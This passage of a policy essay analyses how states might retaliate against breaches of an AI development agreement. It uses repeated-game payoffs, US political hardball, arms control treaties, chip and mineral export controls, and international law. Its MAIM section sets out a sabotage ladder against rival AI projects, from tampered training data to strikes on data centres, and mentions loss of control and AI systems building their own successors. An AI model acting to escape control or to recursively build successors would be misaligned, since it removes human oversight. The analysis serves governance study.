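In the repeated game, suspecting a rival is rarely a good enough reason to cheat first. A government that holds back while its rival cheats loses only 0.4 in that period (1.0 − 0.6) and can then join the race. If it cheats on a rival that would have held back, it gives up years of joint restraint. With a discount factor of 0.9, cheating first is the better choice only if the government thinks its rival is more than 97 per cent likely to be about to cheat.

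If a breach might be decisive, a government needs much less suspicion of its rival for cheating first to be worthwhile. Let *q* again be the chance that advancing alone is decisive. The victim of a decisive breach gets 0.6 in every later period, and neither side gains a permanent lead if both advance at once. When *q* is 0.5, cheating first is worthwhile if the government thinks its rival is more than 57 per cent likely to cheat. When *q* is 0.6, that threshold falls to 26 per cent.

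Two governments that trusted each other completely would keep the agreement at either value, since 0.5 and 0.6 are both below the earlier limit of about 0.65. Without that trust, the same agreement could collapse even if neither government had wanted to break it, and a false rumour of a secret project might be enough to cause this.

In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley, Lenz and Adjodah (2023) surveyed 1,973 American supporters of the two main parties. People were more willing to subvert democratic norms if they believed that the other party's supporters would do so. In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, the researchers told people that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than they had thought. Participants then became more committed to the norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

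Because the researchers changed participants' beliefs, the experiments are good evidence that fear of the other side was a cause and not just an excuse. They also suggest that a politician could make voters tolerate a breach by accusing opponents of planning one. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that Beijing intends to cheat, true or not, could affect American officials in the same way. However, correcting such a belief would be much harder between governments than in a survey, because a government might never recover from wrongly trusting a rival, whereas a participant loses nothing by wrongly trusting the other party.

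### The filibuster

American politics has a longer record of retaliation than AI governance. In 2004 the legal scholar Mark Tushnet coined the term *constitutional hardball* for lawful uses of power that break unwritten rules of restraint. He argued that politicians resort to it when they think losing would be a serious and perhaps permanent setback. A government might see a rival's lead in AI as the same kind of setback.

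The fight over judges in the US Senate shows how retaliation can escalate. Any 41 of the 100 senators could use the filibuster to prevent a vote by refusing to end debate, but for most of the Senate's history senators seldom used it against nominees. Under President George W. Bush, Democrats used it to block several of his choices for the appeals courts. Republicans threatened to abolish it for judges, and in 2005 fourteen senators from both parties made a deal that kept it. Under President Obama, Republicans used it in turn. After they had blocked three nominees to an important appeals court in Washington, the Democratic majority ended the filibuster for all nominations except those to the Supreme Court, in a 52 to 48 vote on 21 November 2013. The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, told the Democrats that they would regret it, perhaps sooner than they thought.

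Republicans won control of the Senate a year later. When Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, they refused to consider Obama's nominee, Merrick Garland, and kept the seat empty until Obama left office. Democrats then filibustered Neil Gorsuch, whom President Trump nominated for the same seat. On 6 April 2017 Republicans ended the filibuster for the Supreme Court too, again by 52 votes to 48.

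Both parties could describe every step as a response to the one before. Democrats could start the story with the obstruction of Obama's nominees, and Republicans with the obstruction of Bush's. Two sides that disagree about who started a dispute will also disagree about which response is proportionate.

It is less certain that retaliation caused the 2017 change. The 2013 vote gave Republicans a precedent and an excuse, but they had kept a Supreme Court seat open for almost a year and had the votes to fill it, so they might have changed the rule without either. The 2013 vote probably did more to ease the second change than to cause it. The exchange was also limited, since both votes left the filibuster for ordinary legislation in place. The day after the second vote, 61 senators from both parties signed a letter defending that filibuster. Either party could expect to be in the minority soon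 and to need it.

Joseph Fishkin and David Pozen, two American law professors, argued in 2018 that both parties had played hardball, but that Republicans had done it more often and more aggressively since at least the mid-1990s. They pointed to differences in the parties' voters, donors, media and views of the constitution. The law professor David Bernstein replied that their examples left out a lot of Democratic hardball. The disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on judgments about which acts count as hardball and how serious each one was.

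### Redistricting from Texas to the 2026 elections

*Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) offers an explanation for such differences that doesn't depend on either party's character. In its formal model, each party holds back from tilting the electoral rules because it fears that the other will retaliate in kind when it gets the chance. The law sets how far each party can go, and therefore how much the other has to fear. The threat of retaliation restrains both parties when their legal limits are about equal, but restraint breaks down when one party can legally do much more damage than the other, because that party has little to fear.

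Suppose each of two parties could gain ten seats per election by redrawing districts, but would lose the equivalent of two to lawsuits and public anger. A party that redraws alone gains a net eight. Once the other responds, the gains cancel out and each party loses two in every later election. A party with a discount factor of at least 0.8 would therefore hold back. Now suppose the other party can win back only five seats. The first party still gains a net three in every election after retaliation, so it will redraw however much it cares about the future.

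American law allows such inequality. States redraw the districts for the House of Representatives, usually once a decade after the census, and the party in power often gerrymanders them, meaning it draws them to its own advantage. Democratic voters tend to live in cities, where mapmakers can pack them into a few districts. The University of Rochester's *Why don't all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?* reports that the political scientists concluded that Republicans could gerrymander "with impunity" and that Democrats were "largely powerless to retaliate".

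In 2025, Trump urged Republican states to redraw their congressional maps mid-decade, and in August Texas adopted one that aimed to win five more seats. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had offered to hold back if Republican states did. After Texas went ahead, California's voters approved a map aimed at five Republican seats. *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) describes California's map as a direct response to Texas. The response was proportionate, but it did not stop the exchange. North Carolina's Republican leaders cited California when they redrew their own map that autumn, and Florida followed in 2026. Virginia's voters approved a Democratic plan in April 2026, but the state's supreme court blocked it.

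Republicans could redraw districts in more states than Democrats could, and the US Supreme Court gave them further opportunities in April 2026 when it weakened the Voting Rights Act, the federal law that protects minority voters. Republicans in Louisiana, Tennessee and Alabama then passed new maps. According to The Downballot's *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet*, California was the only Democratic state that managed to respond in kind. California could match Texas, but the Democratic states together could not match the Republican ones. The Downballot favours the Democrats, but its account agrees with the prediction of Helmke and colleagues.

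Democrats nevertheless won at least 257 of the 435 House seats in November 2026. They took all five seats that California had redrawn, according to The Pulse of NH's *Who won the redistricting war?* Republicans had redrawn 15 seats to flip them, but Democrats held at least 11, including one in North Carolina that NPR's *Republicans tried to gerrymander their way out of big congressional losses* (2026) added once the result was known. Several newspapers and broadcasters concluded that the Republican effort had failed.

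That conclusion is based on comparing the results with what Republicans had hoped for. But breaking the norm helped them if they did better than they would have under the old maps. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, found that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), found that the new maps had backfired only in North Carolina, and only narrowly.

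The exchange changed the national map very little. The Downballot calculates that Trump would have carried 234 districts under the 2026 maps and 230 under the 2024 maps. Retaliation offset most of the Republican gain but did not prevent the breach. The exchange also put millions of voters in districts that politicians had designed to make their votes count for less.

Retaliation did not cause the first breach, but it probably helped mid-decade redistricting spread. Texas had also redrawn its districts mid-decade in 2003, and no comparable national exchange followed. In 2025, California's Democratic response gave other Republican states a reason to act. But President Trump was also pressing those states to redraw their maps, on a scale nobody had in 2003, so it is uncertain how much California's response contributed. Some restraint also survived, as when Indiana's Republican-controlled senate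 rejected a new map in December 2025 despite Trump's pressure.

The exchange may now be slowing down. In *What Democrats’ Sweeping Midterm Wins Could Mean for the Redistricting Battle* (Lee, 2026), political scientist Mark Jones does not expect the redistricting race of 2025 to resume in 2027, because Republicans have used most of their opportunities and Democrats feel less urgency. Democrats also won power in several states. The Downballot counts at most ten states where Republicans could still redraw maps before 2028 and up to twelve where Democrats could, although Democrats face more legal obstacles. It urges Democrats to redraw theirs. Under the deterrence model, the ability to redraw might be enough to restrain Republicans, since they would finally have something to fear.

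An election changed who could retaliate, and courts decided which electoral maps were legal. Neither would happen in a dispute between the United States and China over AI. If an agreement collapsed and one country could do far more than the other, the threat of a matching response would not restrain the stronger country, and nothing would regularly correct the imbalance.

### The end of the INF Treaty

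Arms control has no common court or electorate either. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made its own accusations. The best known was that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. The two countries disagreed about both the facts and how the treaty applied, and several years of meetings resolved neither disagreement.

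The first American retaliation was mild. In December 2017 the United States sanctioned Russian companies involved in the missile and began research on a missile of its own, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody tested it. Russia did not change course, and in December 2018 the United States gave it 60 days to return to compliance. In February 2019 the United States suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations within a day. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later.

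American withdrawal legally ended the INF Treaty, but the treaty had already failed. According to the United States and its NATO allies, Russia had by then deployed the disputed missile, so the treaty was restraining only the side that complied. The United States also had a motive besides punishing Russia. Its officials had complained that the treaty prevented them from matching China, which had never joined and had built many missiles of this kind. A government that already wants to leave an agreement can cite a rival's breach as its reason, which makes it hard for others to tell whether it is retaliating. The same doubt would arise if one of the two leading AI powers responded to the other's breach by resuming a banned training run.

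In the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, the United States could withhold a treaty that Moscow wanted. Thirty years later, it offered Russia little that Russia wanted in return for giving up the missile.

After the treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. In August 2025 it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by that promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

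### New START from suspension to expiry

The New START treaty of 2010 is an example of limited retaliation. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let them inspect each other's forces. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to travel. When President Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, his main complaint was American support for Ukraine, which had nothing to do with the treaty's terms.

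The United States answered with *countermeasures*, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but that international law permits as a proportionate response to another state's breach. In March 2023 it withheld its half-yearly data on nuclear forces, as Russia had done. In June it stopped telling Russia where American missiles and launchers were, cancelled Russian inspectors' visas and stopped sharing data from missile tests. Washington said it would reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance. It left the limit on warheads in place, although American officials could no longer confirm that Russia was keeping to it.

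This retaliation did not bring Russia back into compliance, but it did not escalate either. Neither side used the dispute as a reason to build openly beyond the limits. The countermeasures also did not end the treaty. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so it was due to expire in February 2026 regardless. The remaining question is why they did not replace it.

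Accounts differ on what happened after New START expired. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which draws on Russian state media, reports that Moscow offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if Washington did the same. Moscow says it received no reply. *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that a Russian envoy blamed American eagerness to use spare nuclear capacity. Washington wanted China to join any new agreement, and Moscow wanted British and French weapons to count.

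In late September the Kremlin complained that arms control talks with the US should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). By then any six-month deal would have run out. At Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, Sputnik), but their statement doesn't limit any country's weapons.

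These disagreements over who should join a new treaty would have existed without the countermeasures, and the war in Ukraine did far more to prevent talks. Retaliation was mainly a sign of a collapse that had other causes. It still did harm, because when the treaty expired, neither side had inspected the other's forces for almost six years, and both had stopped exchanging most of the data a new agreement would start from.

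A dispute between the United States and China over another issue, such as Taiwan, could damage an AI agreement. If one side stopped inspections and the other responded by withholding its chip counts, each would know less about what the other was doing, even though neither had exceeded a limit on training. Each would then be more likely to mistake an accident for a breach, or to fear a secret advance and move first.

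## What states could retaliate with in a dispute over AI

When Russia suspended New START, the United States responded by withholding data of its own. A government that caught another breaking an AI agreement could also resume its own development, restrict exports of chips and the materials for making them, cut off access to AI models or cloud computing, or sabotage the offender's projects.

### Five responses compared

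The entries in the table are inferences from arms control, trade disputes and cyberattacks.

| Response | Speed | Cost to the retaliator | Reversibility | Visibility | Likely counter-response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Resume development** | Weeks if prepared, otherwise months | The risks of the new system, and probably the agreement | Training can stop, but a finished model remains | Low unless announced | An open race |
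| **Withhold data or inspections** | Days | Loss of the offender's data in return | High, except for the gap in the records | High | The same |
| **Restrict chips and materials** | Days to announce, months to hurt | Lost sales, and a stronger foreign industry later | The rule is easy to lift, but customers may not return | High | Controls on something the retaliator needs |
| **Cut access to models or cloud computing** | Hours to weeks | Lost customers, and harm to data centres in other countries | High at first | High | A switch to domestic or open models |
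| **Sabotage** | Long preparation, then immediate | Exposed spying methods, and a risk of war | Low | Low if covert, high if a missile does it | Better-protected sites, sabotage in return, or war |

Resuming paused development offsets the offender's gain, but only a government that has prepared can do it quickly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of tests it had prepared in advance. The United States held an underground test two weeks later, but didn't test in the atmosphere again until the following April. Under an AI agreement, a government could shorten such a delay by keeping engineers, chips and plans ready, though its rivals might mistake these preparations for a breach.

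A government can easily withhold data and can resume sending it at any time, but both sides may end up knowing less, as they did under New START.

Chip restrictions take effect slowly because the offender keeps the chips it already has. With a large enough stock, it could finish a banned training run before needing more. Cutting access to cloud computing works faster, since the offender only rents those chips. Cutting access to models can be just as quick, but users may soon find substitutes. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their API access to its models from 9 July. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered to move them to Chinese models.

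Sabotage can do the most damage, although the target may recover. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. It took years to prepare, and Iran soon replaced the machines. Many officials regarded the cyberattacks on American banks that began in 2011 as retaliation, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over them.

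### Chips and minerals, from 2024 to December 2026

The United States and China have already used export controls against each other on a large scale. On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration widened its limits on selling chip technology to China. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into semiconductors and military equipment. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

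In April 2025, during the tariff war, China also imposed controls on seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). The same month, the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American limits. A tariff truce in May did not restore mineral exports. Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets. The United States stopped sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve more mineral exports. By mid-July, the United States had lifted the software ban and told Nvidia it could resume H20 sales.

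This settlement lasted until 29 September, when the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On 9 October China announced controls on rare earths, lithium batteries and superhard materials. For the first time, it claimed authority over rare-earth products made abroad. A foreign product could need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 per cent of its value. King & Wood Mallesons' *China's Major Escalation Of Export Control Measures* (2025) describes these rules as "highly similar" to American ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *China’s new rare-earth curbs target chipmaking industry in retaliation to US restrictions*, the controls covered exports for making advanced chips, much as American controls did. On 10 October Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff.

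Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the blacklist extension for a year. China suspended its October controls and its minerals ban for about as long, but continued to prohibit exports to American military users (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington would add no new technology restrictions as long as China kept supplying minerals. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets arrived too slowly, but the two governments extended the truce in September 2026, to 10 January 2027 (The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026)).

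On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 processors. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad and requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences, according to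 NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

The rule could hurt China badly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast before the rule appeared that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. But The Business Times also reports that shares in SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, rose as much as 9 per cent as investors expected more demand for Chinese chips. The rule also hurt companies elsewhere, with shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to data-centre construction falling by nearly 20 per cent (IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*).

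American officials were divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issued the rule, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS (2026)). The bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its controls, and had asked Congress for wider powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes this history, which could help companies challenge the rule in court.

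On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire on 27 November, but on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027.

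The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* gives several possible reasons why China is taking its time over retaliation. Xi may want calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and Beijing may have been waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce its chip rule. A researcher at China's Commerce Ministry said American agencies had "different practices", which suggests that Beijing did not treat the rule as Trump's settled policy. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained a "re-escalation switch".

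Relations have worsened since. On 25 November the United States proposed a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it could double the rate. On 30 November China announced export controls on advanced humanoid robots. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes the controls as a response to American robot restrictions in July, not to the chip rule. Hours after China's announcement, American agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China (The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*). China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day by listing grievances, including more than 20 measures by the US communications regulator since the Busan meeting (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026)). At the start of December Beijing had still not announced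 the countermeasures it had threatened over chips.

The truce, the suspension of the minerals ban and the grace period for foreign data centres all end between 10 January and mid-February 2027. These short deadlines let each government keep its leverage without using it. They also force the two governments to renegotiate repeatedly, and a quarrel over tariffs could disrupt talks on chips.

Linking issues gave both sides something to trade in 2025, when Washington eased chip restrictions in return for minerals, but it also let disputes over one issue spread to others. An AI treaty linked to this trade might be easier to enforce, but a dispute unrelated to AI could end it. So far the governments have kept talking about AI safety, even in Shenzhen, days after the chip rule appeared. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the earlier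 summits of 2026 produced agreements to extend the truce and to communicate better about AI risks.

Washington restricted chips to preserve its lead and protect its security, and China responded to the restrictions. Neither was retaliating for breach of an AI treaty. The exchange shows how quickly export controls take effect and whom they hurt, but not whether they would make a government abandon a banned training run. They might be less effective at that than they were at helping to reopen trade, because a government close to a decisive lead could accept a temporary shortage of chips or minerals.

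### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage could stop a government from dominating the world through AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could deter any state from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that deters nuclear war.

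One argument is that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeded. They would fear that the rival could use new weapons to overpower everyone else, perhaps even disabling their nuclear forces, or could lose control of the system and endanger them anyway. A state that expected sabotage would not try to get ahead alone.

The paper describes a ladder of increasingly serious responses:

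1. Spies watch the rival's AI projects.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage them, for instance by tampering with training data.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think attacks with missiles or bombs would probably be unnecessary.

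Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on a threat to act before the harm is done. This can avoid the main weakness of ordinary retaliation, which comes too late if a breach is decisive. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) concludes that for MAIM to work, outsiders must be able to detect some stage of AI progress and halt development there, early enough to prevent a smarter-than-human system. The threatened state must also know what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agreeing which projects are acceptable.

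MAIM also depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity at AI companies, because it would make cyberattacks harder and missile strikes more likely. But weaker security would also make a dangerous model easier to steal, so a government would have to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of missile strikes.

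### Objections and replies

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose, using the illustrative payoffs, that successful sabotage returns both sides to joint restraint (2.5). A government that attempts a breakout then gets 2.5 if the sabotage succeeds and 3.2 if it fails, so it never does worse than by complying.

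The threat of sabotage deters a breakout attempt only if failure brings an additional loss. A loss of about 0.08 is enough if sabotage works nine times in ten, but it has to exceed 0.7 if sabotage works half the time. The destruction of a data centre worth billions of dollars would account for some of that loss, so the objection is strongest against sabotage that often fails or does little lasting damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even a state determined to race would have to spend time and money protecting itself, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

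A second doubt is whether governments can see rivals' AI progress clearly enough. Rehman and colleagues fear that a government with poor intelligence would attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, adds that a sudden advance could surprise everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and agreed warnings. They are right that the fear would exist without MAIM, but a false alarm is more dangerous once a government has prepared to attack at signs of a rival's advance.

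Beijing might also see the decisive American AI project without recognising it as decisive. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI work closely, but notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

Critics also say that MAIM has no clear red line. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* contrasts AI development with a nuclear explosion, which leaves no doubt that someone has used a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues propose one red line, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and build their own successors. But a company could automate its research gradually and never take a step large enough to provoke an attack. David Abecassis, a MIRI researcher, argues that recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to act.

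Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the United States could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. This example is weak support for their case, because everyone would recognise an attack that shut down a power grid as hostile, whereas automating another part of a company's research would look like ordinary business. Their better argument is that minor sabotage could serve as a warning, provided the victim understood who had done it and why.

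Retaliation would also be harder if the leading state hid its training in hardened underground sites or spread it across many data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be "dangerously unstable". Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. This is a good argument while frontier training needs enormous sites, but it will weaken if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power required, as Scher and colleagues expect.

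The last objection is that sabotage could start a war. AI data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so the victim might think an attack more hostile than the attacker intended. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frightened states would fight over superintelligence anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder would give them chances to stop. But governments that cannot agree on what tariff is proportionate may also disagree about which rung an attack belongs on.

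Delaney gives MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of delaying American AI development by at least six months. This figure is the product of a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power, a 60 per cent chance that it would then sabotage American projects enough to cause the delay, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. These are personal judgments, but separating them makes it easier to see where the argument could fail. For example, even if China saw the danger and attacked, the United States might escalate instead of backing down.

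Work published in 2026 develops the idea in two ways. Plan A would write the threat into an agreement and improve visibility by replacing much of the spying with auditors and chip counts. Patell and Guest look for ways to reduce the fear that would prompt an attack.

### What international law permits

The law would treat the five responses differently. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows parties to suspend a treaty after another party commits a *material breach*, meaning an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the injured one may suspend or end it. If it has more, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

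The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets any innocent party suspend its obligations under a treaty if one member's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and a treaty capping AI training would probably qualify too. A government normally has to give notice and wait three months before suspending, except in cases of special urgency. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

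A government can also take an unfriendly but lawful step, such as expelling diplomats or ending aid. Lawyers call this *retorsion*, and a government can use it without proving that the other side broke the law.

Countermeasures, like those the United States took over New START, must meet stricter conditions, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out in 2001. The injured state must first call on the offender to comply, then give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to act urgently to protect its rights. It must aim to restore compliance, not to punish, and may suspend only obligations it owes to the offender. The response must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible, must not involve the threat or use of force, and must end once the offender has met its obligations.

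Retaliation can be proportionate without being identical to the act it answers. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from running flights to Paris that switched to a smaller aircraft in London. The United States prepared to block Air France's flights between Paris and Los Angeles. An arbitration tribunal found the American response not clearly disproportionate, even though the Air France flights were worth more than the Pan Am flights, because the dispute also involved a principle.

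Withholding data fits the rules on countermeasures best, because a government can start sharing again as soon as the offending state complies. Resuming development fits them badly, because a finished model would still exist after both sides were complying again. Suspension under Article 60 would provide a better legal basis for resuming development, but the normal three-month wait could be longer than the time available to respond. Drafters could write a shorter period into the treaty.

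Restrictions on chips, minerals, models and cloud computing are often retorsion, because no general rule obliges a country to sell them. But the United States and China both belong to the World Trade Organization, which limits export bans but allows exceptions for security. If a restriction broke WTO rules and no exception applied, the government would have to justify it as a countermeasure, and many lawyers doubt that it could do so within the WTO system. China's use of the word "countermeasures" in November 2026 does not settle the legal status of its response. Controls that reach data centres in Singapore or Malaysia are harder to justify, because another state's breach does not cancel the retaliating state's obligations to those countries.

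Bombing a data centre would be a use of force, which the UN Charter permits only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. On the usual reading, training an AI model is not an armed attack, however dangerous the model might become. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as "an act of war", but current law does not support that claim, and they are predicting that norms will change.

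Cyber sabotage that caused no physical damage might not count as a use of force, so it could qualify as a countermeasure, but only in response to a breach of international law. No treaty currently forbids building superintelligence. Secret sabotage would also conflict with the duty to give notice. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter even if nobody knows who carried out an attack, but an anonymous attacker cannot tell the victim what to do to make the attacks stop. A treaty that banned dangerous training runs and required prior warning could give limited cyber sabotage a better legal basis, though it would not make a missile strike lawful.

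## How monitoring changes the incentive to cheat and to retaliate

A government must learn of a breach early enough to respond in time. Monitoring makes early discovery more likely, but it costs money, exposes secrets and sometimes produces false alarms. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates the amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating on an AI pause and the amount two rivals would agree to pay for.

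### Two limits on monitoring

In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind it consider pausing frontier development for 36 months while they continue safety research. The game runs in this order:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, which is the average number of findings per month that it would produce against a cheat. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, each side pays 27*m*, whatever happens later.
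3. Each side decides whether to pause or secretly advance.
4. If only one side advances, monitors may discover it at any time during the response window, which is 12 months at the start.
5. If they do, the side that paused chooses whether to restart its own development or keep waiting.

Gan's four illustrative payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Gan assumes that each country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control of AI at 4. In an open race, the two countries share control equally, face a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe and spend 0.8 on development, so each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8, or 1.0. Joint restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe to 10 per cent and the cost to 0.2, so each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. A country that breaks out successfully gains full control but faces a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, so it gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2. The country that waited gets 0.8 ×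 1 − 0.2, or 0.6. Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values given to survival and control.

As in the repeated game, the threat to restart is believable because racing is more advantageous than waiting. A party considering cheating must therefore weigh its chance of being caught.

If findings arrive at random at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that none arrives within 12 months is e^(−12*m*). A cheat gets 3.2 if no finding arrives and 1.0 if one does, so on average it gets 1.0 + 2.2e^(−12*m*). Complying is at least as good when this is no more than 2.5, which requires

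*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/12 ≈ 0.032.

The cost of monitoring doesn't affect this calculation, because both sides have already paid it. It does affect whether they sign. Joint restraint is worth 1.5 more to each side than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. This requires

*m* ≤ 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056.

Since 0.032 is less than 0.056, the two sides can agree on a level of monitoring that deters both. A race is still possible, as it was in the repeated game.

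At the lower limit, monitors would need an average of 31 months to find a breach and would have only a 32 per cent chance of finding one within the 12-month window, so a breakout would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even this level of monitoring is enough to deter a calculating government, because it would lose more than twice as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. Its payoff would fall by 1.5, from 2.5 to 1.0, if it were caught, and rise by 0.7 if it succeeded. A 32 per cent chance of losing 1.5 cancels out a 68 per cent chance of gaining 0.7.

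Many governments would find this much too risky, because a rival might misjudge its chances, value dominance more than Gan assumes, or have a reckless leader. Keeping the chance of a successful breakout below 10 per cent would require an *m* of about 0.19, more than three times the most either side would pay for. Even if they paid for that maximum, a breakout would succeed about half the time. In this model, monitoring protects an agreement by making cheating unattractive, but it does much less to stop a government that cheats anyway.

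### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, both sides stop trying to improve their best models but keep buying chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research each year. A secret programme that begins late in the pause therefore moves faster than one that begins early.

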